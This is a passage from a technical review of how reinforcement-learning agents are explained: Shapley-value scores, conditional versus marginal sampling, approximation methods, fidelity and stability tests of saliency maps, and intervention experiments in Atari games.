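$$v_{\text{prediction}}(C) = \sum_{u} p(u \mid s_C)\, \hat V(u).$$

Explaining outcomes takes more than an average because the return depends on what the agent does. We therefore define $v_{\text{outcome}}(C)$ as the expected return from $s$ when the agent acts on partial information every time it is in $s$ and on full information everywhere else. In $s$ it uses the probabilities from $v_{\text{behaviour}}(C)$. Computing this requires the environment or a model of it, because the network alone does not determine where a different action leads. The score is local because information is missing only in $s$, whereas the sepsis study removed a reading in every state at once.

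### The road junction

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the three explanations with the road-sign car. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the car turns right. At the second, the sign points left and gives a distance of 2 miles, and the car turns left and arrives. The reward is −1 for each turn and 10 for arriving. Turning left at the first junction would also have led to the destination, by a route of equal length, but turning right at the second would have taken the car off the map and ended the episode.

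The car's return is therefore 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. A wrong turn at the second junction gives −1, so choosing at random there gives an average of 4. Without either feature, the probability of each turn is 0.5 and the predicted return is 8.5, because the car spends half its time at each junction. Either feature alone is as informative as both, because each value on the sign occurs at only one junction.

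| Junction | Quantity explained | Both known | One known | Neither known | Score of each feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Probability of turning right | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| First | Return | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| First | Predicted return | 8 | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 |
| Second | Probability of turning left | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Second | Return | 9 | 9 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Second | Predicted return | 9 | 9 | 8.5 | 0.25 |

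At the first junction, the direction on the sign gets credit for the turn but none for the return, because both routes are equally long. A map of action probabilities would highlight the sign, and a reader might well wrongly conclude that the car needs it there. At the second junction, the same feature contributes 2.5 points of return. The prediction scores are negative at the first junction only because the car still has further to go, so they don't indicate a fault in the sign or the policy.

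The equal split between direction and distance depends on an assumption about what the car does with partial information. Beechey and colleagues also consider a car that follows the direction when it is visible and otherwise turns at random. This car behaves exactly like the first whenever the whole sign is visible, but the direction now gets 0.5 for the turn and the distance gets 0. At the second junction, the direction gets all 5 points of return.

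Averaging signed prediction scores over states cannot give one ranking of features for the whole policy. In the table, each feature's prediction scores are −0.25 and 0.25, which average to zero. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's signed scores for a given action's probability or for the predicted return always average to zero over visited states, because the baseline is itself an average over those states. An analyst can average absolute values instead. Outcome scores need not average to zero, and in this example they average 1.25 per feature.

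### Why a value network explains only a prediction

Removing a feature from a value network's input changes the network's estimate of the return, but not the agent's actions or the return it collects. The feature's score therefore measures how informative the feature is about the return. It doesn't measure whether the agent would do worse without the feature, though many analysts describe such scores as showing which features matter for the agent's success.

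Prediction scores can all be zero even when some features affect the outcome. Beechey and colleagues show this in noughts and crosses, with an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent. Every game ends in a draw, so every state has a value of zero. A correct value network therefore outputs zero whatever its input, and all nine squares get a prediction score of zero. But in the position they examine, the agent loses at once unless it blocks a line. The outcome scores are highest for the opponent's two marks on that line, since an agent that could not see them might fail to block.

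The scores can also have opposite signs. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is correct and in the right place. This clue gets large positive scores for behaviour and outcome because it helps the agent choose its next guess. The clue's prediction score is strongly negative because it leaves two possible codes, while learning that no letter was correct would have left only one.

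Several earlier studies, including ones on traffic signals and power grids, applied SHAP, a widely used package for computing Shapley values, to value functions. By this reasoning, those studies explained predictions, as did the Breakout value maps by Greydanus and colleagues. A deep Q-network is a partial exception because its value estimates also select the action. A perturbation that reorders the Q-values explains a change in behaviour, but measuring the effect on the return still requires playing the game.

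### Conditional or marginal sampling

The scores in the junction table rest on conditional sampling, in which the replacement values come from visited states that match the known features. The main alternative is marginal sampling. The analyst leaves the known features as they are and copies the hidden ones from any visited state, whether or not the combination makes sense:

$$v(C) = \sum_{u} p(u)\, \pi\big(a \mid s_C,\, u_{\bar C}\big),$$

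where $u_{\bar C}$ stands for the values that the hidden features have in $u$.

The choice between conditional and marginal sampling can determine the result. Suppose one network uses only the direction on the sign and another uses only the distance, and both make the same turns at both junctions. Conditional sampling gives each feature 0.25 for either network, because either value is enough to identify the junction. Marginal sampling gives 0.5 to the feature the network uses and 0 to the other, but it has to query the network with a sign that points right and says 2 miles, which the car never encounters.

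Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal sampling on causal grounds. Their simplest example is the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, where both inputs are 0 or 1 and always equal. Conditional sampling gives $x_2$ a score of 0.25 or −0.25, although the function ignores it. Marginal sampling gives it zero. They argue that an input's effect on the output should be measured by setting that input by hand and letting the others vary as they normally do, which is exactly what the marginal formula computes. Even if two features are correlated in the world, each is a separate cause of the network's output, and the explanation is of the network. SHAP's inventors had defined their scores by conditional sampling and used marginal sampling only as an approximation, but Janzing and colleagues concluded that the scores should be defined by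 marginal sampling.

An unread feature can get credit even though nullity holds, because the four properties apply to $v$, and under conditional sampling $v$ depends on the data as well as the network (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019, *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*). Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes in which seven of the ten features had no effect, and conditional sampling still gave those seven non-zero scores. Conditional sampling also fails on continuous measurements. If no other row of the data shares any of a patient's exact readings, revealing one reading identifies the patient, the remaining readings add nothing, and every feature gets the same score. This is also why the scores at the junction were equal. Averaging over near matches helps, but the scores then depend on how close a match must be.

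One argument for conditional sampling is that marginal sampling can create unrealistic inputs. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where marginal sampling can combine "never married" with "husband". The training data contains no such people, so the network's output for them may be arbitrary. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes an image classifier that tends to label any picture with scattered black pixels a dog. Removing pixels by blackening them would produce scores that reflect this tendency more than anything in the original photograph.

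Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how often this leads to mistakes. They generated data with 20 features that normally agree, plus a few outliers in which the first five features disagree with the rest, and trained a detector that identified every outlier. They counted an explanation as correct if those five features got the five highest scores. Marginal sampling failed about a quarter of the time with very little noise in the data and two thirds of the time with the most noise, while conditional sampling failed far less often. Marginal sampling mixes values from different rows, which breaks the agreement between features and creates new outliers. The test assumes that the detector relies on the same pattern that was used to create the outliers. If it relied on some other pattern, the test would count even a perfectly accurate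 explanation as wrong.

Frye and colleagues' census experiment is harder to dismiss. They trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions agreed on 98.5% of the data. The marginal score for sex dropped to zero, while conditional sampling gave much the same explanation for both versions. An auditor who looked only at the marginal score would approve a network that treats people almost exactly as before, presumably because other features reveal their sex. A defender of marginal sampling can reply that the retrained network does not use the sex column. I think both sides are right, because marginal sampling measures which inputs the network uses, while conditional sampling measures what information its decisions reflect.

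In a further experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The results matched the conditional scores of a single model trained on all ten. Conditional scores are therefore a good guide to which features are informative. But because they match results obtained from many other models, they are of correspondingly little use for finding what is peculiar to the model being explained, which is often what an analyst of a trained policy wants to know.

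Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional sampling. They argue that a neural network uses every input at least a little, so features it ignores completely are rare outside contrived examples, and that a policy's response to an impossible state has no clear meaning. The first argument seems weaker than the second, because a network may use a feature too little to matter in practice, and conditional sampling can still give that feature a large score. Reinforcement learning also adds a complication that was absent from the older debate, since retraining that changes which states the agent visits can change the conditional scores in $s$ even if the network's output in $s$ stays the same.

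Marginal sampling seems better for studying sensor failure, because a broken sensor produces the kind of mismatched inputs that the method tests. Conditional sampling is safer for detecting hidden reliance on a sensitive attribute. If there is time, it makes sense to compute both, since a large difference between the results suggests that some features can substitute for one another.

It is not always clear which method produced a published score. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, but according to Beechey and colleagues, the SHAP package uses the marginal one. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) covers a third variant, which draws each hidden feature independently and so produces even more combinations that cannot occur. The analysts in that study rated this variant the clearest, but a clarity rating does not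 measure accuracy.

### Approximating the sums

An exact Shapley value requires $v$ for every subset of features, and each additional feature doubles their number. Beechey and colleagues put the practical limit at about the size of a 4 × 4 game of Minesweeper, which has 16 squares and roughly 175,000 states. The 16 squares form 65,536 subsets, and each subset requires an average over the states. Analysts can sample random orders of the features instead of evaluating every subset, but they have to start again for every new state and whenever the policy changes.

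*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces FastSVERL, which trains networks to estimate both $v$ and the Shapley values. One network learns $v$ by predicting the policy's action probability from a state whose hidden features are replaced by a marker that never occurs in real data. Many states look alike once some features are hidden, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average probability over those states, which is the conditional average that defines $v$. The method therefore doesn't need an explicit distribution for the hidden features. A separate network takes a state and an action and outputs the scores of all features at once. Training pushes the scores of the features in a random subset $C$ to add up to $v(C) - v(\varnothing)$, and a final correction spreads any remainder equally so that efficiency holds.

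Outcomes are harder, because each pair of a state and a subset of features defines its own small reinforcement-learning problem. Beechey and Şimşek train a single value network that takes the state being explained and the subset as extra inputs. It can learn from the agent's stored experience or from new play. Learning from stored experience was faster in their test, but it works only if that experience covers the states a less informed agent would reach.

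They checked the method on a version of Mastermind with eight features and 53 states, small enough to compute exact answers. Every network's mean squared error fell below 0.01. That is a loose guarantee on its own, because it allows typical errors of up to 0.1, while the behaviour scores at the junction were only 0.25. Errors also accumulated, so a network trained on another network's estimates was less accurate than one trained on exact values.

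The amount of training needed grows more slowly than the number of feature subsets. In a grid world with adjustable dimensions, it depended mainly on the number of states, and adding features without adding states made little difference. Beechey and Şimşek also tested larger versions of Mastermind, from 24 features and at least 43 million states to 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Across these versions, the network for $v$ needed 1.1 to 1.3 million updates, and the network for the scores needed 0.71 to 0.78 million. No one can compute the exact scores at this size. A low training loss for the score network means that it fits the estimated $v$, including any errors in that estimate.

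They offer one worked example from the largest version, in which the agent has to find a four-letter code made of As, Bs and Cs. After four guesses, the agent plays CCCB. The scores are high for the second, third and fourth guesses and neutral for the first, which they interpret as sound strategy, calling the first guess redundant. But the first guess is not redundant under the rules of the game, because the later three leave two possible codes, CCBC and CCCB, and only the clue for the first guess, AACA, rules out CCBC. The neutral score may be an approximation error. It may also be legitimate, because the agent chose its second guess in response to the first clue, and that choice may carry the same information. Either way, they accepted a plausible interpretation too readily. Beechey and colleagues report a similar mistake in their earlier work, where they interpreted the scores of a taxi's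 two coordinates after accidentally swapping them.

A faster variant doesn't use a network for $v$. Whenever training requires a value of $v$, the variant draws one visited state that matches the known features and uses the policy's output there. Single draws are noisy, but the noise averages out over training. In the small Mastermind game, this halved the total training time and matched the accuracy obtained with exact values. Finding a matching state is easy when features take a few discrete values but nearly impossible when they are continuous. Beechey and Şimşek name continuous states as a key open challenge for the whole method, so it is still largely unusable in robotics and medicine, where explanations might matter most.

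Atari frames have too many pixels to remove in every combination. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) therefore uses a convolutional network to compress each stack of four frames into 16 numbers, which serve as the features. It records 1,000 episodes, computes Shapley values for the visited states, and fits simple models that imitate the policy. Decision trees earned almost exactly the original return in Ms. Pacman and 98.9% to 102.7% of it in Road Runner, excluding an agent that pressed the same button throughout. Results were uneven in Lunar Lander, where behaviour was a poor guide to outcomes, as it was at the junction. For a deep Q-network, the tree agreed with the policy in 78.0% of states and earned 45.6% of its return, while a logistic regression agreed in only 73.0% and earned 198.4%.

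The returns are evidence about the imitators but not about the Shapley values, which aren't used to fit the imitators. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) describes an earlier version of the method that did use the Shapley values. It grouped states with similar values into one cluster per action, looked for points on the borders between clusters, and trained the simple models on those points alone. ReShap drops this step and trains on every recorded state.

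Two details make the ReShap scores hard to interpret. For policies that output a single action, the paper's formula averages the actions. In Atari games, action numbers are arbitrary labels, so the average of actions 1 and 3 is action 2, which may be unrelated to both. The 16 features also have no plain meaning. A high score for feature 13 doesn't show whether the agent was reacting to a ghost, a pellet or a wall, and Qian and colleagues leave giving the features meanings to future work. Lunar Lander doesn't have this second problem because its features are physical quantities such as speed, angle and contact with the ground.

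## Testing the scores and the explanations built on them

An explanation based on importance scores can be wrong because the scores misrepresent the network, for instance when the output changed because of the replacement value rather than the missing feature. It can also be wrong because the conclusion drawn from accurate scores is false. For example, a network can depend heavily on the bricks in Breakout even if the agent is not trying to tunnel through them.

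Fidelity is the degree to which scores reflect what the network computes, and an analyst can test it on single observations. Testing an explanation based on the scores usually means changing the game and watching how the agent plays. It makes sense to test fidelity first. Otherwise, when an explanation fails, the analyst can't tell whether the scores were inaccurate or misinterpreted.

### Planting a feature with known importance

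There is normally no known answer to check a map against, because nobody knows in advance which features a trained network uses. Greydanus and colleagues created one by adding "hint pixels" to the top of each Atari frame, where one bright pixel marked the move that a strong expert agent was most likely to make. They trained new agents to imitate the expert, which an agent could do just by reading the hint. Control agents had the same training with random hint pixels, so they had to learn from the game itself. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level. The researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play, but the blur maps showed a clear difference in all three games.

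The control agents make this result convincing. Both groups had hint pixels in the same place, so position alone can't explain why the pixels scored high in only one group. But the test is easy. The hint stands apart from everything else on the screen and is enough by itself to choose the action, whereas real features overlap and can substitute for one another. A method could find the hint and still rank the ball and the paddle in the wrong order. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that this is the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified a map, and that they had inserted the feature themselves. Even here, the correct ranking isn't fully known, because an agent that can read the hint may also use the ball, and in some frames the maps were high on both. Scrambling the hints during play would show how much the agent depended on them.

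Greydanus and colleagues also surveyed 31 students, who watched a hint-reading agent and a control agent play Breakout, first without maps and then with them. The number who said the control agent had the more robust strategy rose from 11 (35.5%) to 18 (58.1%). The number who chose the hint reader fell from 15 (48.4%) to 8 (25.8%), and five students could not tell either time. Before seeing the maps, most students said the hint reader mainly used the ball, but afterwards most said it used the hint pixels.

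Everyone saw the maps second, so some of the improvement may come from watching the agents twice. A more serious limit is that these maps were accurate. The survey shows that people can use an accurate map to spot a bad agent, but they might believe an inaccurate one just as readily.

### Randomising the weights

Another test takes less work because it doesn't require a specially trained agent. The analyst replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and computes the map again. If the map reflects what the network learned, it should change a lot. Adebayo and colleagues proposed this test for image classifiers in 2018, calling it a "sanity check", and found that some popular kinds of map hardly changed.

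Huber and colleagues applied this test to five perturbation methods: black squares, the blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA, RISE and LIME. They used DQN agents for Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite, with 1,000 frames from each game. They randomised the output layer first, then one more layer at a time, and compared each new map with the original using three similarity measures. To check that low similarity meant the maps were different, they also compared pairs of random maps, whose average similarity was below 0.04 on every measure.

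Most methods passed, but the blur maps did not depend much on the output layer, which is worrying because that layer affects the decision most directly. Huber and colleagues tried two modifications. Painting the circles black instead of blurring them made almost no difference. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of all actions together, made the maps depend far more on the output layer. The researchers suspect that the original formula measures a general disturbance across the outputs.

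A short calculation supports this. The last layer of a DQN is normally linear, so if a blur changes the activations just before it by $d$, the Q-values change by $Wd$, where $W$ is the matrix of the layer's weights. Suppose the entries of $W$ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and there are $n$ actions. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Wd\|^2 = n\sigma^2\|d\|^2.$$

The squared distance is on average a fixed multiple of $\|d\|^2$, so a region that strongly disturbs the earlier layers tends to score high regardless of what the output layer has learned. The change in a single Q-value is a weighted sum of the entries of $d$, so with random weights it can be positive, negative or zero.

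LIME also did badly on one similarity measure, which compares edges, but this was probably a false alarm. LIME gives every pixel in an image segment the same score, so the borders between segments stay in place even when all the scores change.

Passing the test is weak evidence of fidelity, because a program that ignored the network and returned new random noise each time would get a nearly perfect score. Huber and colleagues therefore use the test only to find methods that do not work at all.

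### Restoring pixels in order of importance

The most common fidelity test is input degradation, in which the analyst removes pixels, highest scores first, and measures how quickly the output falls. This test is nearly circular for removal scores, which are themselves computed by removing pixels and measuring the output. Huber and colleagues therefore started with every pixel in the frame replaced and restored 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, beginning with the highest scores. If the map is good, the output for the chosen action should rise early, which gives a large area under the curve.

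They used two replacements, black and random noise, and measured two outputs. The first was the chosen action's Q-value divided by its Q-value on the intact frame, which mostly reflects how good the situation is. The second was the advantage, the chosen action's Q-value minus the average over all actions, which reflects the preference for that action. Before the comparison, they tried 4,918 combinations of settings on a small set of frames and kept the best of those that took at most three seconds per map.

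The table gives the average areas for Pac-Man. The column headings name the output and the replacement used in the test, and the rows name the method and the replacement used to make the map.

| Map | Q-value, black | Advantage, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black squares | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Grey squares | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
| Blur, all actions | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
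| SARFA with black circles | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blur | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

No method does well in every column. Maps made with black squares are best at finding pixels that raise the Q-value from a black frame (LIME, which the table leaves out, comes close with 2.47 to 2.83), but they do worse than a random map when the test uses noise. Maps made with grey squares show the opposite pattern. Blurring was supposed to reduce this dependence on what replaces the pixels, and Huber and colleagues were surprised to find that it did not.

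The choice of method therefore depends on which output the analyst wants to explain and which replacement is meaningful for the task. SARFA was generally best for the advantage, and plain squares for the Q-value. In Pac-Man, for example, the displayed score helps to predict future reward, but a player doesn't need it to choose a move. The other methods frequently marked the score as important, while none of the SARFA maps that the researchers inspected highlighted it. RISE came closest to working well for both outputs, although it was well behind the best method for each.

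The pattern is less clear in the other games. In Breakout, LIME did best on most measures, but the results also varied most from frame to frame. In Space Invaders, when the test used noise and measured the advantage, a random map scored 0.89 and beat every method in the main comparison. Grey squares later reached 1.04, but the standard deviations were around 4 over 1,000 frames, so the gap of 0.15 could easily be chance.

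The areas also reveal a problem with the test. The Q-value is divided by its value on the original frame, so an area of 3.08 means that, on average, partly restored frames had about three times the Q-value of the original. A few frames with very small original values could inflate this average. Even so, a map may score well because it finds fragments that the network wildly overestimates. Huber and colleagues also found that their agents sometimes gave a completely replaced frame a higher value than the original. Agents never see such frames in training, so insertion and deletion tests have the same problem with unseen inputs as the scores they are meant to check.

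*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, lists further choices that affect these tests, such as how many pixels to change at once and whether to measure the predicted label or the correct one. It also describes two remedies, which are to use replacements that resemble real data, or to remove the high-scoring features from all the data and retrain the model so that the altered inputs are no longer unfamiliar to it. An earlier benchmark that used retraining found that several methods were hardly better than random rankings. But retraining produces a different model, and a retrained agent may also visit different states.

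A third remedy is to train the network to handle the interventions beforehand. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls scores faithful only if they predict the effects of a stated set of interventions within a stated tolerance, and if the model learned to handle such interventions during training. For an Atari agent, this would mean hiding random regions of the screen throughout training. That might well make the scores more reliable, but it can't help anyone explain a policy that already exists.

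Published fidelity figures are hard to compare because researchers use the word for different measurements. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) distinguishes how far the output drops when the top features are removed, how far it drops when only those features are kept, and whether the scores add up to the total change in output. Shapley values add up by definition, so they pass the last test even if the effect of each subset is badly estimated. In reinforcement learning, according to Cheng and colleagues, researchers commonly remove the features or states that an explanation calls critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls. They may then remove the others, which should make little difference. Measuring performance is closer to what matters in practice, but it combines many effects, because the size of the loss after an early mistake depends on everything that happened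 afterwards.

### Maps that change when the output does not

It would also be troubling if a change too small to see produced a different map. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for such changes in photographs. For an image $x$ with map $I(x)$, they looked for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big)$$

under the condition that the predicted label stays the same. Here $D$ measures the difference between two maps, and $\epsilon$ limits the change in each pixel value. They tested plain gradients and two more elaborate methods on 512 photographs that the network had labelled correctly.

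Even randomly raising or lowering every pixel value by 8 left, on average, less than 30% overlap between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after. This noise changed the map's overall shape fairly little, but deliberate changes could move the high scores elsewhere. In one case they moved from a truck to a cloud above it, while the network still labelled the picture "trailer truck".

Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that the maps were wrong. A gradient map describes the slope of the output at one exact input, and the slopes at the two inputs really were different. For the function $\max(0, x)$, for example, moving $x$ from −0.01 to 0.01 changes the output by only 0.01 but changes the slope from 0 to 1. Stability is therefore a separate property from fidelity, since a map that was the same for every input would be perfectly stable but useless.

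The experiments covered image classifiers and mainly gradient-based maps, so they don't settle how stable removal scores are for policies. For a score of the form $I_i(s) = f(s) - f(s'_i)$, where $f$ is a single output, there is at least a simple bound. If $t$ is a slightly changed version of $s$, then

$$|I_i(t) - I_i(s)| \le |f(t) - f(s)| + |f(t'_i) - f(s'_i)|.$$

The score can change substantially only if the network's output changes substantially, either on the real frame or on the frame with feature $i$ removed. Changes on the real frame are easy to check. The frame with the feature removed is an unfamiliar input, and a policy that is stable in normal play may not be stable on it. A sensible test is to add noise of one or two grey levels, keep only the cases in which the action and the logits barely change, and compare the feature rankings with and without the noise. If the rankings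 differ a lot, an explanation of a single frame isn't very reliable.

### From a map to a testable claim

None of these tests shows whether a verbal explanation is true. Atrey and colleagues examined how researchers had used saliency maps of reinforcement-learning agents. Of 90 papers, 11 used the maps as evidence, making 46 claims in total. In all 46, the researchers took the high-scoring areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain the agent's behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

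Eight of the claims are from Greydanus and colleagues, including their accounts of the winning shot in Pong, aiming in Space Invaders and tunnelling in Breakout. None of the eight had been tested directly. The test with hint pixels showed that the method can find a planted feature, but not that every later interpretation is correct.

One of the three exceptions shows that a useful test may be very simple. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pacman agent had memorised a route, so they put an extra pellet right next to it. The agent went past without eating the pellet. By contrast, another claim was that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues could not see how any experiment would refute this, because the claim does not specify what the agent would have done differently if it had understood.

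They recommend putting every explanation into the same form:

> *X* is salient ⇒ the agent has learned *R*, resulting in behaviour *B*.

*X* is a set of things a person can identify in the image, *R* is what the network has supposedly learned to recognise, and *B* is something the agent does over many frames. Put in this form, the tunnelling explanation has parts that can each turn out to be false: the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, so it moves the paddle to hit the ball there.

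To test such claims, they changed the game's state and let the game draw the new frame, which avoids the smeared or blacked-out images that removal produces. They used ToyBox, a version of several Atari games that lets the experimenter set the position of every object. A good intervention changes the state but preserves what the claim is about. For example, it might move a wall sideways with its tunnel intact. Moving the agent might change its distance from enemies, its escape routes and its next reward at once, so any effect would be hard to interpret.

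The agents were networks without memory, trained with an algorithm called A2C. The researchers computed gradient, blur and object-masking maps.

### Moving the bricks

Atrey and colleagues tested whether the Breakout agent had learned to recognise tunnels by moving the whole wall sideways. If it had, the scores around a tunnel should have stayed about the same, but they fell when the wall moved left and rose when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, and the pattern still did not follow the tunnel. They concluded that the high scores depended strongly on location, so a tunnel appearing just before the scores rise is not enough to show that the tunnel caused the rise.

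This rules out a general ability to recognise tunnels, at least for this agent. The agent may still aim at the one tunnel it usually digs, since it may rarely have seen a tunnel anywhere else. The experiment also measured scores rather than aim. Counting how often the agent hit the ball into the moved tunnel would test the behavioural part of the claim more directly.

### Changing the displayed score

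Amidar is a maze game in which the player must cover paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues hypothesised that the agent used the score to track its position along its route, which would explain why it followed similar paths in different games. They altered the displayed score in four ways, running 50 samples of each and analysing the first 1,000 time steps. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in the displayed score's saliency, both measured against normal play.

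| Displayed score | Object-masking map | Blur map | Gradient map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.27 | −0.10 | not given |
| New random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.29 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls at every step | 0.12 | −0.09 | 0.26 |

The agent's reward changed under all four interventions, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the displayed score followed nearly the same course over time as in normal play. The largest correlation between differences in saliency and differences in reward was 0.29, so saliency differences account for only about 8% of the variation in reward differences. The paper describes all but one of the four object-masking correlations as statistically insignificant, but its appendix lists very small p-values for three of them. This discrepancy matters little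 because with 1,000 time steps even a correlation of 0.1 is statistically significant, and successive steps in a game are not independent. The researchers set the saliency to zero and froze the reward once an agent had died, which could create some correlation by itself.

An agent can behave differently while its importance maps look similar, because a typical importance score measures how much the output changes but not in which direction. Suppose the agent's logits for left, up and right are all 0 when the game score is hidden. They become 2, 0 and 0 when the screen shows "120", and 0, 2 and 0 when it shows "0". Half the squared difference from the hidden-score logits is 2 in both cases, so the two maps are identical where the number appears. But the agent prefers left in the first case and up in the second, and a different turn at a junction can lead it into an enemy.

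This result partly supports the maps. They indicated that the network depended on the displayed score, and changing the number did change how the agent played. But the proposed reason failed. If the agent looked up its next move from the score, fixing the number for a whole game should have been among the most damaging changes. Instead, Atrey and colleagues single out the two interventions that made the number change erratically. The agent may simply have reacted badly when a part of the screen that had always changed regularly stopped doing so.

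### Moving the enemies

In the saliency maps of Amidar, enemies also seemed to become more salient as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first measured this relationship over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved salient enemies closer to the player and further away.

With object-masking maps, the correlation between distance and saliency in ordinary play was weak for four of the five enemies and −0.28 for the other, so the pattern a person had seen in the videos was apparently very weak. (The paper prints −0.298 for one of the four weak correlations, but its p-value of 0.35 implies −0.03.) After the researchers moved the enemies, all five correlations were between −0.07 and 0.04.

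The paper reports that the blur maps showed no correlation either, but the results in its appendix are less clear. In ordinary play, all five correlations were between −0.19 and −0.32, with closer enemies tending to score higher, as the hypothesis predicted. After the interventions, the only correlation with a small p-value was −0.13, for the enemy with the most data. The blur may explain part of these correlations because, unlike object masking, it can't separate objects a few pixels apart. The player's figure is nearly always salient, so some of its importance ends up in a nearby enemy's score.

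Distance was also a rough measure of danger. Atrey and colleagues added the horizontal and vertical distances, but an enemy a few pixels away on another path may be harmless, while a more distant one on the same path is a threat. The experiment is good evidence against the claim that closer enemies are more salient, but weaker evidence that the agent ignores danger.

All three experiments come from two games and one training algorithm. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions would work poorly on agents with memory, because that memory may still hold the state before the change. Huber and colleagues object that when a hypothesis fails, an analyst cannot tell whether the map was unfaithful or the human misread it, and that the method takes a lot of human effort. The objection about failed hypotheses is fair, but an analyst can largely meet it by testing the map's fidelity beforehand.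 The effort is harder to avoid, because someone has to think of an intervention that fits each claim.

### Following the scores through training

Beylier and colleagues address much of this criticism. They compute each object's share of the total score on a fixed set of observations and track that share throughout training. They also compare agents trained under different conditions, test the agents' behaviour, and repeat the main analyses with other kinds of map. A map that responds only to edges or bright colours would do so at every stage of training, so changes in these shares over time are better evidence of learning than a single map.

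In Breakout, agents trained with four algorithms developed similarly at first. Before their performance noticeably improved, the shares of the bricks and the displayed score fell, while those of the ball and paddle rose. The bricks' share later rose to about 60% in DQN and the related QR-DQN, which both learn Q-values, but stayed at about 20% in A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly.

Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played nearly as before. As a control, the researchers recoloured the displayed score and the wall above the bricks, which together covered a similar number of pixels to the bricks. This had no measurable effect on any agent.

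This is a much better test than showing that a map looks plausible, because the scores corresponded to specific failures that the agents' ordinary performance had not revealed. But it mainly compares two families of algorithms, which differ in many other ways. The result would be stronger if the bricks' share also predicted the loss among agents trained with the same algorithm.

Their second experiment used two versions of Pong with two balls. Hitting the second ball earned a reward in only one version. The researchers gave 20 trained agents per version 100 trials each, in which an agent could reach only one ball. The agents mostly went for the ball with the higher share, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this. Some agents that had never earned anything from the second ball still sometimes went after it, and their maps had also marked it as somewhat important.

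The third experiment is less conclusive. A simulated arm had to press one of four buttons, using both vision and information about its own joints. When the buttons were always in the same places, the agents relied more on the joint information. Agents trained with buttons that moved by 10 centimetres gave the buttons a significantly higher share. But those agents also did far worse, averaging a performance score of −4.5 compared with 76.4, so the two groups differed in skill as well as in what they had to look at. Moving the buttons for the agents trained with fixed ones would show more directly whether they had stopped using vision.

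The Breakout and Pong patterns also appeared in gradient and perturbation maps, but the reported check for the buttons used only gradient maps. Someone must define and label the objects in advance, so the method can miss properties such as the distance between two objects or an object's speed.

*IMPACT-VLA* (2026) combines scoring and behavioural testing for robot policies that follow written instructions. It divides a task into phases and replaces one kind of input, such as a camera image, during one phase. The robot continues from wherever its altered actions have taken it, with new observations at every step, and the score measures how much the replacement affects whether the robot completes the task. An input that changes the next movement but not the result therefore receives a low score, a distinction missing from the Amidar maps. However, the replaced inputs may still be unlike anything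 in training, and each score requires complete runs of the task.

### Building a system whose workings are known

Maier and colleagues want to supply the missing ground truth for attributions. They rebuilt the Atari 2600 console as a program that lets gradients pass through it and exactly reproduces the original's memory and screen in all 64 games they tested. Every operation in the machine is known, so researchers can compare an attribution with what the machine does. The team demonstrated this by tracing how the joystick affects the picture.

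The idea comes from a 2017 study by Jonas and Kording, who applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor closely related to the one in the Atari. Even with perfect data, the methods produced structure that looked meaningful but did not show how the chip was organised. Maier and colleagues can now test whether the methods used on neural networks recover how those networks are organised.

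The rebuilt console is a far harder test than a planted pixel because thousands of known parts interact. But it exposes the workings of the game machine, not those of the policy that plays on it. A method that correctly traces a pixel back to a byte of game code might still fail on a trained network, where information is spread over many weights and no designer decided what each weight should do.

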